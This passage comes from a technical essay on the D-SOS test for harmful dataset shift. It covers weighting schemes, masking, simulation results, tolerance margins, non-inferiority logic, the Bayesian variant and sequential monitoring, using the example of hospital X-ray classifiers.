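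D-SOS has somewhat less power than the plain AUC to detect a general decline, but much more power to detect a few very bad cases. It is a sensible choice for a hospital worried about a broken machine, though the plain AUC would be better if the concern is slow wear.

### How improvements hide bad cases

All the figures so far assume that the other new cases are no better than before. If those cases have improved, the test can miss the faulty ones, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in T.

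Suppose 5% of new X-rays score above every reference X-ray, while better equipment lowers the percentile of all the others to 0.9 times its former value. The mean of u³ is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9³ × 1/4 = 0.223

and T is 0.074. This is lower than the 0.083 expected for samples that are alike, so D-SOS almost never raises an alarm. Without the improvement, the same faulty images would set off an alarm about nine times in ten. An even smaller improvement is enough to hide them: if the other X-rays fall to 94% of their former percentiles, T is back at 1/12.

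Raising k doesn't help much. The statistic is still below its normal value at k = 4 and doesn't exceed it until k reaches 15. By then it depends almost entirely on the few highest-ranked cases.

A partial AUC can remedy this, because it ignores all thresholds below a cut-off and with them most of the improvement, but only if the cut-off is high enough. In this example, a partial AUC over the top tenth of thresholds does not help. Between the 90th and 100th percentiles, the reference sample's contamination rate falls steadily from 10% to 0, so it averages 5%, and the new sample's rate is 5% at each of these thresholds. The averages are equal, so the gaps cancel as they did over the whole range. Over the top twentieth of thresholds, the reference average is 2.5%, and a test with 1,000 cases on each side would raise an alarm about 99% of the time. However, the operator must choose the cut-off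 before seeing how bad the faulty images are.

Even when nothing is masked, the power of a partial AUC depends heavily on where the faulty cases score. Over the top tenth of thresholds, its efficiency is 29 when the faulty cases score above the whole reference sample, about four times that of D-SOS, but only 0.08 when they are spread over the top half. In the situation in the last row of the power table, the chance of an alarm would be about 17%, compared with 53% for D-SOS.

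Another remedy is to take the largest gap between the two contamination rates instead of an average, so that opposite gaps at different thresholds can't cancel each other. Clémençon and colleagues describe a test of this kind that raises an alarm if the ROC curve is too far from the diagonal at any point. If only distances above the diagonal count, this is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

The largest gap in the example is only five percentage points, at the very top of the distribution. With 1,000 cases in each sample, chance alone produces a gap of at least 5.5 points somewhere about 5% of the time. A test that uses 5.5 points as its threshold would therefore raise an alarm on only about a quarter of such samples. The same threshold applies to the whole curve, and it is this high mainly because chance gaps are widest in the middle of the distribution.

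Dividing each gap by its standard error before looking for the largest removes this handicap. At the top threshold, the gap between about 50 new X-rays and no reference ones is about seven standard errors. One of Zhang's tests works on this principle but is two-sided, so an operator must leave out the thresholds where the new sample has fewer outliers. Higher criticism, which Hur and Liang mention as a standard tool for detecting a sparse mixture of unusual cases, is similar. The operator can get a p-value for any of these by shuffling fixed scores, as for D-SOS.

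An alarm from such a test means that the new sample is worse at some threshold, even if it is better at most of them. The test usually has less power to detect a mild decline in all scores than a test that averages over thresholds, because it relies on the evidence at one threshold. A hospital that knows which machine took each image can more simply run D-SOS separately for each machine, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests.

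Masking also depends on the score. Clémençon and colleagues explain that the ideal score for telling two samples apart is the likelihood ratio, the density of a case in the new sample divided by its density in the reference sample. With that score the ROC curve never dips below the diagonal, so there are no opposite gaps to cancel. A well-trained two-sample classifier comes close to this ideal and avoids masking, but, as already described, it also gives improved cases high scores. A score with its own meaning, such as expected cost, can distinguish better from worse, but improvements can then mask bad cases.

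### Kamulete's simulations

To measure power, Kamulete compared D-SOS with two equality tests on simulated data. The classifier test trains a classifier to separate the two samples and tests its unweighted AUC. The energy test compares the distances between new and reference cases with the distances within each sample. D-SOS used the score from a two-sample classifier, so the comparison measures how well each test detects differences, not how well it ignores harmless ones.

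The cases came from two equally common round clouds of points whose centres differ by two standard deviations in every measurement. According to the supplement by Kamulete, both samples had 400, 800 or 1,600 cases with 4, 8 or 16 measurements each, and there were five kinds of shift:

| Shift | What changes in the new sample | Intensities |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The minority cloud becomes the majority | 49%, 47% or 45% becomes 51%, 53% or 55% |
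| Corrupted sample | Some cases come from a cloud absent from the reference sample | 1%, 2% or 4% of cases |
| Mean shift | One cloud's centre moves in one measurement | By 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 |
| Noise shift | One measurement varies more in one cloud | Variance of 1.1, 1.2 or 1.4 instead of 1 |
| Dependency shift | Two measurements become correlated in one cloud | Correlation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 |

Kamulete tested each kind of shift at three intensities, three sample sizes and three numbers of measurements, which makes 27 settings per kind. Nine settings without shift bring the total to 144. Kamulete repeated each setting 500 times.

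D-SOS with sample splitting beat the classifier test in 34 settings, tied in 110 and never lost. D-SOS with out-of-bag scores beat the energy test in 37 settings, lost in 26 and tied in 81. It was weak under label shift and on corrupted samples.

The many ties are expected, because many of the settings are too hard or too easy to separate two decent tests. With 400 cases in each sample and a label shift from 49% to 51%, even an operator who could see which cloud every case came from would detect the shift only 14% of the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 1,600 cases and a shift from 45% to 55%, the same operator would almost always detect it.

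The weakness under label shift fits the efficiency table. An ideal score would place one cloud above the other, so the extra cases would spread over roughly the top half of the percentiles, and D-SOS has less power than the plain AUC when faulty cases are spread that widely. This makes it harder to explain why D-SOS never lost to the classifier test. If both tests used equally good scores, the classifier test should have led in the stronger label shifts by as much as eight or nine percentage points of power. Each power estimate from 500 repetitions has a standard error of about two points, so a strict rule for declaring a winner may have counted such leads as ties. The counts alone don't show how large the differences were.

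The poor result on corrupted samples is more surprising for a test that puts most weight on the worst cases. The result has at least three likely causes.

The weight u² gives the highest-ranked cases only moderately more influence, and ranks do not reflect how extreme an outlier is. Even if a perfect score placed every corrupted case above every reference case, D-SOS would raise an alarm only 44% of the time with 16 corrupted cases among 400, compared with 25% for the plain AUC and 88% for a partial AUC over the top tenth. With four of the 400 cases corrupted, D-SOS would raise an alarm 10% of the time.

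In practice the forest also has to learn the score from very few corrupted cases. When only four new cases are corrupted, the trees that score one of them have learned from an average of two of the other three. The corrupted cases lie in a separate region, but two examples are hardly enough for the forest to learn that this region belongs to the new sample. The hospitals would avoid this problem by using a score that doesn't have to be learned from the new data.

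The design of the simulation also helps the energy test detect label shifts and corrupted samples. According to the supplement, distance-based tests lose power when only a few of many measurements change, and the experiments generally change only one. That is true of the mean and noise shifts, and a dependency shift involves two. But the two clouds differ in every measurement, so a label shift or a corrupted sample changes all of them at once, and the energy test can add up the small changes. The corrupted cases also lie four to eight standard deviations from the reference cloud, which increases the distances directly.

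D-SOS's 37 wins and 26 losses partly reflect how many settings of each kind the study contained. In a study made up mostly of corrupted samples, D-SOS might well have lost overall. A hospital also cannot use the simulations to estimate how often D-SOS would detect a rise in errors, because they included no deployed classifier.

The p-value procedure also affects power. Sample splitting should be the weakest of the three that Kamulete compared, because it leaves fewer cases for the test. In the earlier example of 5% extreme outliers and 1,000 cases on each side, halving both samples reduces the chance of an alarm from 90% to about 67%, even if the score is just as good. If the out-of-bag version raised many more alarms than permutation with refitting, it would not necessarily be more powerful, because too many false alarms make a test look more powerful than it is.

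### Why an operator can't pick the weights afterwards

Kamulete left tuning the weights to future work. Trying several weights and reporting the lowest p-value raises the false-alarm rate, as does choosing a threshold after seeing the counts.

Trying several weights inflates the false-alarm rate less if the weights are similar. For k = 0, 2 and 4, the three statistics have correlations between 0.82 and 0.98 when there is no shift. An operator who raises an alarm whenever any of the three p-values is below 0.05 will have a false-alarm rate of about 7.5%. Adding a partial AUC over the top tenth as a fourth choice raises the rate to about 10%.

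False alarms become more frequent when the operator also tries different score functions. Magnani and colleagues showed this on simulated particle collisions from the 2020 LHC Olympics, a contest for finding rare signals in physics data. They tried six classification algorithms and five tests, and keeping only the most appealing result produced false alarms more often than the stated rate of 10%.

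The easiest protection is to choose the weight using other data. The hospitals could look at an old month when they know a machine was faulty, see which k would have detected the fault best, and use that k from then on. The p-values for later months stay valid because those months had no influence on the choice. The weight will suit the old fault better than a new kind of fault.

### Combining several weights

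An operator who doesn't know which shift to expect can run tests with several weights and correct for multiple testing. Clémençon and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level among the tests, as an operator can also do with several scores. With three weights and a total level of 5%, each test would have a level of 1.67%, which is stricter than necessary because the statistics are so highly correlated. They note that this correlation makes the power of the combined test hard to analyse, and leave the question open.

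For fixed scores there is a better correction:

1. Compute T_k for each weight, subtract its expected value and divide by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis.
2. Keep the largest of these standardized values.
3. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "new", and repeat the first two steps for each shuffle.
4. Compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima.

The p-value is valid because the test takes the maximum of the same three statistics on every shuffle as on the actual data. The alarm threshold for the maximum is about 1.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for a single test and 2.13 if the operator instead divides the significance level by three.

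| Faulty cases among 1,000 new ones | D-SOS alone | Level divided by three | Shuffled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, above every reference case | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 10%, evenly over the top half | 53% | 45% | 57% |

These approximate calculations suggest that the shuffled maximum would be slightly better than D-SOS in both situations. It takes almost no extra computing time. Nobody seems to have tested it on real monitoring data. It also doesn't prevent masking, because all three statistics fall when most cases improve.

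### Tuning on held-out data

Magnani and colleagues go further and let the data choose the score and the test automatically. Their method, ACODE, is meant for detecting and counting outliers in a sample, but the same steps would work for choosing the weights in D-SOS:

1. Set aside part of the reference sample for tuning.
2. Pool the remaining reference cases with the new cases, without keeping track of which is which.
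3. Compare this pool with the tuning cases using each candidate weight, and keep the weight that gives the strongest evidence of a difference.
4. Use that weight to compare the remaining reference cases with the new cases in the usual way, with a p-value from shuffling.

The weight chosen in step 3 depends on the pool as a whole, which shuffling the labels in step 4 doesn't change. Every shuffle would therefore have led to the same weight, so the test keeps its false-alarm rate. If the operator had chosen the weight by comparing the new cases directly with the reference cases, shuffling the labels could have led to a different weight.

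The drawback is that faulty cases make up a smaller share of the pool than of the new sample. In their simulated experiments, Magnani and colleagues tuned on 250 reference cases, kept 750 for the final comparison and had 1,000 new cases. If 50 of the new cases are faulty, they are 5% of the new sample but only 2.9% of the pool. With the D-SOS weight, the expected z statistic in the tuning step is then about 1.1, so the choice between similar weights would be close to random, though choosing the wrong one would reduce power only slightly.

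ACODE nevertheless performed nearly as well as an ideal operator who knew the best combination of classifier and test in advance, on both simulated and collision data. Its performance was fairly stable across tuning sample sizes and got worse only when tuning data were extremely scarce. On the first simulated dataset, the Wilcoxon test was the most informative of the fixed tests, ahead of the version with more weight on high scores. So extra weight on the tail does not always help, even when the goal is to find outliers.

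### Learning the weights from scratch

The operator doesn't need a list of candidates either. The best weight for each rank is the density of the faulty cases at that rank, so a program can estimate this density from the pooled sample and use the estimate as the weight. Magnani and colleagues prove that if the estimate converges to the true density, such a test can have the same power in large samples, and for weak shifts, as one that uses the true density.

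One experiment compared the tests on outliers that a simulated adversary had hidden. For each outlier, the adversary generated three ordinary cases and kept the one closest to the decision boundary of an outlier detector. None of these cases looks strange by itself, but together their scores vary too little. The five tests with fixed weights became ineffective, while the test with learned weights still had high power.

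That flexibility is a problem for monitoring a classifier. D-SOS is one-sided because its weights are never negative, so a higher score can only push T upwards. A learned density can peak at middling or low scores, and the test would then raise an alarm because the new cases are unusually ordinary or unusually good. An operator who wants to know whether the data are worse should restrict the program to densities that never fall as the score rises. The learned weight would then miss the adversary's outliers, as D-SOS would.

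The weights can also influence how a program learns the score. Clémençon and colleagues split the sample and learn the score function that maximizes the chosen rank statistic. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) provides the theory of how well such a score generalizes to new data. Learning the score this way makes sense for a hospital only if it wants to detect any difference at all.

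Weights can also give more influence to particular cases, such as images from a ward where problems are common. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, study this for tests that decide separately about each new case. Classical theory requires the weights to be fixed in advance or independent of the p-values of the ordinary cases. Their method pairs each new case with a reference case, and they show that weights learned from the new sample are acceptable under a weaker condition, which is that the weights stay the same if the two cases in any pair are swapped.

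This resembles the reason for pooling in ACODE, because in both methods the procedure that sets the weights must not depend on which cases are new. But Sun and colleagues control the share of false discoveries among the cases their method flags, not the false-alarm rate of a single test on the whole sample, so their guarantee would not cover a version of D-SOS whose weights vary by ward.

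## How much worse is too much: sample size and tolerance margins

Better weights help a hospital that has too few cases, but with a million cases, even a tiny rise in bad cases sets off an alarm. All the ways of getting a p-value for D-SOS compare T with the values it takes when the two samples are interchangeable, and none includes a margin for how much worsening is negligible. Yet the title of Kamulete's paper refers to "non-negligible" adverse shifts, and Kamulete describes the null hypothesis as the new sample being "not substantively worse" than the reference sample.

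### The tolerance that comes with the sample size

Suppose a share θ of the new cases score above the whole reference sample and the rest are like the reference cases. The mean of u³ is then θ + (1 − θ)/4, which gives

T = 1/12 + θ/4

Each 1% of such extreme cases raises T by 0.0025, whatever the sample size. But the alarm line moves towards 1/12 as the samples grow, because T varies less by chance.

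| Cases in each sample | 5% alarm line | Share of extreme cases that brings T to the line | s-value if 1% of new cases are extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0903 | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0855 | 0.88% | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0840 | 0.28% | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0836 | 0.09% | 258 |

At the shares in the third column, the chance of an alarm is about one half. So D-SOS tolerates some worsening, but the amount depends on how many X-rays the hospitals have. Sample size is a poor substitute for a judgement about patients when the hospitals decide whether about 880 very bad images in a million matter.

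Mild shifts behave the same way. If the scores follow a normal curve and all rise by a hundredth of a standard deviation, T rises from 0.0833 to 0.0842. With 1,000 cases in each sample, that increase is 0.2 standard deviations of T, too small to notice. With a million in each, it is 6.4 standard deviations, and an alarm is practically certain. An equality test had a z of 7 in the brightness example, so D-SOS is almost as sensitive to a shift like this.

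Kamulete's simulations could not have revealed the problem because they used at most 1,600 cases in each sample, and at that size the line corresponds to about 2.2% extreme cases.

### Do the weights, the ranks or the s-values solve it?

D-SOS gives less weight to changes among safe cases, but it can still raise an alarm over them when the samples are large enough. If every X-ray in the less worrying half of the new sample moves up by one reference percentile point and the worse half stays as it was, D-SOS needs roughly 15 times as many cases as a test of the plain AUC to detect the change. With a million cases in each sample, D-SOS still raises an alarm about 94% of the time.

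Using ranks limits how much any single case can change T, but even a slight excess of high scores, if real, still becomes statistically significant in a large sample.

The score function is a better protection, because a change that leaves every score unchanged, such as the brightness update with an error score, does not affect T. But few real changes have exactly zero effect, and D-SOS cannot treat a nearly harmless change as harmless.

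An operator could instead read T as an effect size, since its expected value barely depends on the number of cases. After the rise of 0.01 standard deviations, a random new image outscores three random reference images 25.3% of the time instead of 25%. Anyone who sees those two figures will probably ignore the change, whatever the p-value. This works for a person reading a report, but not for a system that sends an alarm whenever p is below 0.05. The reader also still has to decide which values of T are too high, and T is ambiguous. A rise of 0.0025 can mean that 1% of images are worse than anything in the reference sample, or that all scores have risen by 0.03 standard deviations.

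Kamulete also argues that s-values make it possible to define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. In the simulations, two tests counted as equivalent if their s-values differed by no more than 1, or one coin toss. This is a reasonable way to compare two tests on the same data, but it is of little use for judging whether two samples are practically the same, because an s-value measures what Kamulete calls "the strength of evidence" against the null hypothesis. In the last column of the table, the s-value for the same 1% of extreme cases ranges from 1.9 to 258. Ignoring s-values below 10 only lowers the p-value threshold for an alarm to about 0.001.

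### Putting a margin into the null hypothesis

The remedy is to choose a margin m, the amount of worsening to tolerate, and change the null hypothesis to

T ≤ 1/12 + m

An alarm then means the data show more worsening than the operator agreed to accept. If the hospitals will tolerate 2% of extreme images, the margin is 0.02/4, or 0.005, and the highest tolerable T is 0.0883. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the allowance for chance variation is about 0.007, so the alarm line moves from 0.090 to about 0.095.

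The new line corresponds to 4.8% extreme images with 1,000 cases, 2.9% with 10,000 and 2.1% with a million. As the number of cases grows, the line now gets closer to the 2% the hospitals chose but never falls below it.

The margin reduces the test's power in small samples. If 5% of new X-rays are extreme and each sample has 1,000 cases, the margin lowers the chance of an alarm from about 90% to about 54%. With 10,000 cases, the chance is close to 100% even with the margin.

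### Why shuffling no longer works

Shuffling the labels produces pairs of samples that are alike, so the shuffled values of T centre on 1/12. They don't show how T varies when its true value is 0.0883, which is what the operator needs to know. The null variance from the section on p-values has the same limitation.

Many different shifts have a true T of 0.0883, but T varies more under some than others. When 2% of the new cases are extreme, the standard deviation with 1,000 cases in each sample is 0.0043 instead of 0.0042, so using the old formula would do little harm. But if improvements partly offset a large group of very bad images, as in the earlier example of cancelling gaps, T's variance exceeds the null variance and the test would raise too many false alarms.

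The operator should therefore estimate the variance from the two samples as they are. For large samples with few ties, the percentile form of T gives

variance of T ≈ (variance of u³/3 over new cases) / n_new + (variance of h over reference cases) / n_ref

For each reference case, h is the sum of u² over the new cases that score higher than it, divided by n_new. If the samples are alike, both variances equal 1/112 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A bootstrap can replace the formula. It resamples each of the two samples separately with replacement, recomputes T, and repeats this a few thousand times.

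Standard software for margin tests follows the same principle. When comparing two proportions, the commercial statistics program JMP estimates the standard error at the hypothesized limit of the margin, not at a difference of zero.

### Non-inferiority trials have the opposite burden of proof

Kamulete likens D-SOS to non-inferiority trials in medicine, and the Python documentation for samesame's *nit* describes it as a non-inferiority test "with no pre-specified margin". The comparison does not hold, because D-SOS lacks the margin that those trials set in advance and is designed to prove something different.

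A non-inferiority trial compares a new treatment with an established one, often because the new one is cheaper or easier to take. Its null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin. Only strong data can reject that, and the rejection is positive evidence that any loss is tolerable. Stefan Wellek's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses of Equivalence and Noninferiority*, whose second edition came out in 2010, is a standard work on such tests, and the R package *EQUIVNONINF* contains its programs. In the terms of D-SOS, the null hypothesis would be

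T ≥ 1/12 + m

This is the reverse of the hypothesis for an alarm. Companies that test product changes make the same distinction. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* defines an inferiority test as one that detects clear harm but does not confirm its absence, and a non-inferiority test as one that confirms any degradation is smaller than a preset margin. By that definition, D-SOS is an inferiority test with a margin of zero.

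This distinction matters most when the p-value is high. The guide to the leg discomfort trial describes a large p-value as "insufficient evidence of being worse" and adds "noninferior" in brackets, as if the two meant the same thing. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner's *Beyond “non-significant” results* calls this kind of reading one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one.

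The leg trial had only 70 patients. A rough calculation from its p-value of 0.12 puts the upper 95% limit for T about 0.065 above its value for similar groups. T would rise by that much if a quarter of the patients on the new treatment did worse than everyone on the standard one. The data can't rule out a difference of that size, so they fall far short of showing non-inferiority.

The hospitals can answer both questions with one confidence interval for T. If the lower 95% limit is above 0.0883, they have grounds for an alarm. If the upper 95% limit is below 0.0883, they have evidence that the new images are acceptable. If the interval contains 0.0883, they need more data. For example, with 1,000 cases in each sample, an observed T of 0.085 has limits of about 0.078 and 0.092, so the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 cases in each, the limits are about 0.083 and 0.087, so the hospitals have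 evidence that the new images are acceptable.

For routine monitoring, the alarm is usually enough. Before the hospitals approve a new type of X-ray machine for use with the classifier, they should have positive evidence that its images are not worse by more than the tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.005, they need about 4,400 cases in each sample to have an 80% chance of getting that evidence if the new images are no different.

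Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to see here?*, apply non-inferiority testing to checks of model assumptions, where people also want to show that nothing is wrong. One such assumption is that the outcomes of two groups would have followed parallel trends without a policy change.

### Deriving a margin from the cost of errors

Drug regulators have a natural reference point for the margin. The EMA, the European Medicines Agency, gives absolute efficacy as the typical aim of a non-inferiority comparison in a draft guideline, which means that the new drug must work in its own right, and not merely do almost as well as its rival. The equivalent for the hospitals would be the point at which they would be better off without the classifier. They will normally want to act well before that, when the harm of carrying on exceeds the cost of doing something about it:

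tolerable share = cost of responding / (cases × cost of an error × extra error rate on extreme images)

Suppose the classifier gets 10% of ordinary X-rays wrong and 50% of the extreme ones, so the extra error rate is 0.4. The hospitals process 10,000 X-rays a month, an error costs them $500 on average, and investigating and retraining costs $40,000. The tolerable share is 40,000 / (10,000 × 500 × 0.4), or 2%, which gives the margin of 0.005.

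That assumes the fault would last a month. If nobody would otherwise find it for six months, it would do six times as much harm, so the tolerable share would fall to 0.33% and the margin to 0.0008. This calculation won't give a precise margin, but doing it requires the hospitals to write down the assumptions that matter.

A margin on T also doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy. In the example, the margin allows the overall error rate to rise by 0.8 percentage points. If the score instead ranked every error above every correct prediction, and the shift made ordinary errors more common without creating extreme images, the error rate would have to rise by 2.2 points from 10% for T to rise by 0.005. The hospitals should therefore derive the margin from the kind of shift they fear most. They could mix known faulty images into held-out ones until the expected cost reaches the limit, compute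 T for the mixture, and subtract the value of T for samples that are alike.

Other methods let the user state the tolerance in more familiar units. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) tests whether the share of contaminated data exceeds a threshold the user picks. In an experiment with 30% contamination, power fell as the threshold rose, because the gap to detect was smaller. A tolerance can also apply directly to the model's performance. *Sequential harmful shift detection without labels* adds a tolerance to the reference rate of large errors, and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* sets performance criteria in advance.

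### The Bayesian version

Two functions in the dsos package let the user set a threshold for T, which can include a margin, although the documentation doesn't present it that way. The main one, *bf_from_os*, estimates the probability that T is above a threshold, using a Bayesian bootstrap. The code in *R/bayes-factor.R* works as follows:

1. Give every reference case a random weight, so that some count for more than one case and others for less, and scale the weights to add up to the number of reference cases. Do the same for the new cases.
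2. Compute T with these weights.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times. The resulting values form the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of T is in light of the data.
4. Report the share of values above the threshold as the probability of an adverse shift.

The default threshold of 1/12 gives this version no margin either. If one new X-ray in a thousand is extreme and each sample has a million cases, the function will typically return a 97% probability of an adverse shift. With the default, its results stay close to the ordinary p-values. The package's GitHub page includes an example with a real shift, for which dsos gives odds of 37.5 and 43.4 from two Bayesian calculations and 30.25 from the p-value. For the leg discomfort trial, samesame converts the Bayesian result back into a p-value of 0.116, compared with 0.12 from shuffling.

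Raising the threshold to 0.0883 turns the function into a test with a margin of 0.005. If T is 0.090 with 1,000 cases in each sample, the probability of an adverse shift is about 94% with the default threshold and about 65% with the higher one. The hospitals care whether the shift exceeds the margin, so the second figure is the relevant one, and few of them would retrain a classifier because of it. The bootstrap also reweights each sample separately, without assuming that the two are alike, so it avoids the variance problem that rules out shuffling.

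The function also returns a "Bayes factor", which it computes as the probability of an adverse shift divided by the probability of none. Strictly, this ratio is the posterior odds. A Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds, so the two are equal only if the prior odds were even. Even prior odds may be a fair assumption for a threshold of 1/12, but they are harder to defend once the operator has raised the threshold. An R package for medical trials, described in r-universe's *Computation of Bayes Factors for Common Biomedical Designs* (2022), has a function for computing Bayes factors in non-inferiority designs with a continuous outcome.

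Tied scores can push the dsos statistic far above the default threshold of 1/12 even when the samples are alike, and bf_from_os would then wrongly indicate near-certain harm. bf_compare also calculates a threshold from the data as the median of T over shuffled labels, which Kamulete recommends for small samples. An operator with tied scores can compute the same median, add the margin and pass the sum to bf_from_os as the threshold.

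Kamulete's Python package has changed how it handles the threshold. The class in samesame's *nit* compares T with its average over shuffled labels and offers no other threshold. The function in samesame's *Additional controls* lets the user set the threshold and again defaults to 1/12. samesame's *Shift testing* describes an interface in which the Bayesian calculation is an option of the main test for harm, and setting a threshold without turning that option on returns an error. None of these versions lets the user include a margin in the p-value.

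No full account of the Bayesian test seems to have been published, so operators have only the code and its short documentation, and no study of how often the reported probabilities are right. The 2023 dsos documentation lists a manuscript by Kamulete, "Are you OK? A Bayesian test for adverse shift", as in preparation. The citation in samesame gives the year 2025 and a slightly different title, which describes the test as sequential, but no journal or conference.

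## Whether an alarm means lower accuracy: comparison with tests of model performance

When D-SOS is run with a margin, an alarm means that the outlier scores have worsened by more than the operator agreed to tolerate. It implies that the classifier makes more mistakes only if the score still ranks errors above correct predictions in the new data, which the hospitals can't check without new diagnoses.

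### Alarms without errors, and errors without alarms

An alarm can even coincide with better accuracy. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulate two classes with equal spread whose centres are two standard deviations apart. One class makes up 75% of the reference data, and the classifier is the most accurate one possible for that mix. Suppose the classes are patients with and without pneumonia on a ward for lung disease, and those with pneumonia are the larger class. The classifier then misclassifies 6% of the pneumonia patients and 33% of the others, or 12.7% of all patients.

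If the share with pneumonia rises to 90%, the overall error rate falls to 8.7%, because fewer patients are in the group the classifier handles badly. But the average predicted risk rises. With predicted risk as the outlier score and 1,000 cases in each sample, T averages about 0.098, above the alarm line of 0.090, so D-SOS raises an alarm more than nine times in ten.

D-SOS can also miss a drop in accuracy, even when the images don't change. Suppose doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, and 6% of all patients, whom the classifier used to label correctly, now count as healthy. The classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 16%, but with any score computed from the X-rays or the outputs, D-SOS raises an alarm only 5% of the time. If the hospitals had the new diagnoses and used the prediction error as the score, D-SOS would raise an alarm about 94% of the time, assuming the new errors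 have similar scores to the old ones.

None of Kamulete's experiments compared alarms with the measured accuracy of a deployed classifier, so they do not show how often alarms coincide with losses of accuracy. Kamulete does allow scores that are "proxies for predictive performance". The iris example with the densest flowers comes closest to such a comparison, because one of its scores was the measured error of a forest trained for the test.

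### Testing the error rate directly

An operator who can get a few labels may not need a proxy. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the proxy is a score that ranks a random error above a random correct prediction 80% of the time. A test of the ordinary AUC then needs 1,000 cases in each sample to detect the rise three times in four. If the hospitals know the old error rate precisely, 70 new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses give the same chance of detection. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the classifier gets 12 or more of them wrong. The X-rays have to be selected at random, not taken from the first patients to receive a diagnosis.

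Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test of this kind for continual use. Its null hypothesis is

R_new ≤ R_ref + ε

where R is the classifier's risk, meaning its average loss, and ε is the tolerance. The loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or any other measure that has an upper and a lower limit. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the loss on a labelled reference sample and compute an upper confidence bound, U, for the true risk.
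2. Each time new labels arrive, compute a lower confidence bound, L, for the risk on the new data.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L exceeds U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The operator can also state the tolerance as a percentage of the old risk, or set a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy. The guarantee holds for any type of shift, including a change in the definition of pneumonia.

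The researchers came across the D-SOS preprint while preparing their own paper and named two differences. Kamulete judges a shift by outlier scores, whereas they judge it by a drop in accuracy or a rise in another chosen loss. D-SOS is also run once, for instance at the end of a year, whereas their test can raise an alarm at any time.

The two-class simulation used a tolerance of five percentage points and 1,000 reference cases. Uncertainty about the reference risk added about 2.5 points, so L had to exceed the measured reference error rate by about 7.5 points. The test would therefore rarely detect a true rise of six points, even though that exceeds the operator's tolerance. A larger reference sample would reduce the uncertainty and help the test detect smaller harmful rises.

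The researchers also gave a neural network handwritten digits distorted in various ways, in batches of 50, and tested whether its error rate had risen by ten points. In 50 runs per condition, ordinary digits showed no loss of performance. Some distortions were harmless, and only shifting the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, a model gave each photograph a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. The researchers added three levels of fog and tolerated a five-point drop in how often the set included the right label. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

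These results are good evidence that the test can avoid raising alarms over visible but harmless changes. An outlier score based on appearance could easily have ranked the distortions in the wrong order. The drawback is that the hospitals must keep collecting diagnoses, although these can arrive late and in batches.

### Checking every day

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, as planned. If a hospital ran 30 independent tests, one a day, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in the month. Daily D-SOS tests are not independent because they share a reference sample, and with 1,000 cases in each sample the chance is about 40%. But the false alarms come in clusters, because a reference sample that happens to have too few high scores makes every later day look worse.

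Checking one growing sample repeatedly causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas computed an ordinary confidence bound at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000, with a 10% error rate for each check. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, but with continual checking the share of sequences with at least one wrong bound quickly rose above 10%.

The simplest correction is again to divide the level by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests at an overall level of 5%, each test gets a level of 0.0137%. With 1,000 cases in each sample, this raises the D-SOS alarm line from 0.0903 to 0.0987. The share of extreme X-rays that brings T to the line rises from 2.8% to 6.2%, and a permutation test needs at least 7,299 shuffles. If monitoring has no planned end, the hospital can divide a level of 3% by the square of the day's number, which gives about 0.003% on the thirtieth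 day. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections waste power because they ignore how much successive results overlap.

They use confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every new case, and with 95% probability every interval contains the true value. One way to construct it is with a program that starts with $1 and, before each case, bets against a hypothesis such as "the error rate is 10%", at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the program has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the operator can reject the hypothesis if it does, no matter how often they have checked the results. The interval contains every value not yet rejected.

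Confidence intervals that stay valid under repeated looks are wider than those valid for a single look. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 cases, the formula's 95% interval for the mean is 0.26 wide, compared with 0.12 for a single-look interval.

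The same method could make D-SOS sequential, since 3T is the average of u³ over the new cases and u³ lies between 0 and 1. The hospitals could use half of the reference sample to convert scores into percentiles, and the other half in place of the labelled reference sample in Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, with u³ as the loss. They would not need diagnoses. A margin of 0.005 on T would become a tolerance of 0.015. Nobody seems to have published a sequential D-SOS with such a guarantee, and this version would still detect worse scores rather than lower accuracy.

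### Detecting a sudden change after a long quiet period

When the data may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since monitoring began. After a long period of good performance, this average can be slow to reflect a sudden failure. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 10% on the first 10,000 X-rays and 30% after that. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average does not pass 15% until another 3,333 X-rays, and the confidence bounds delay the alarm further.

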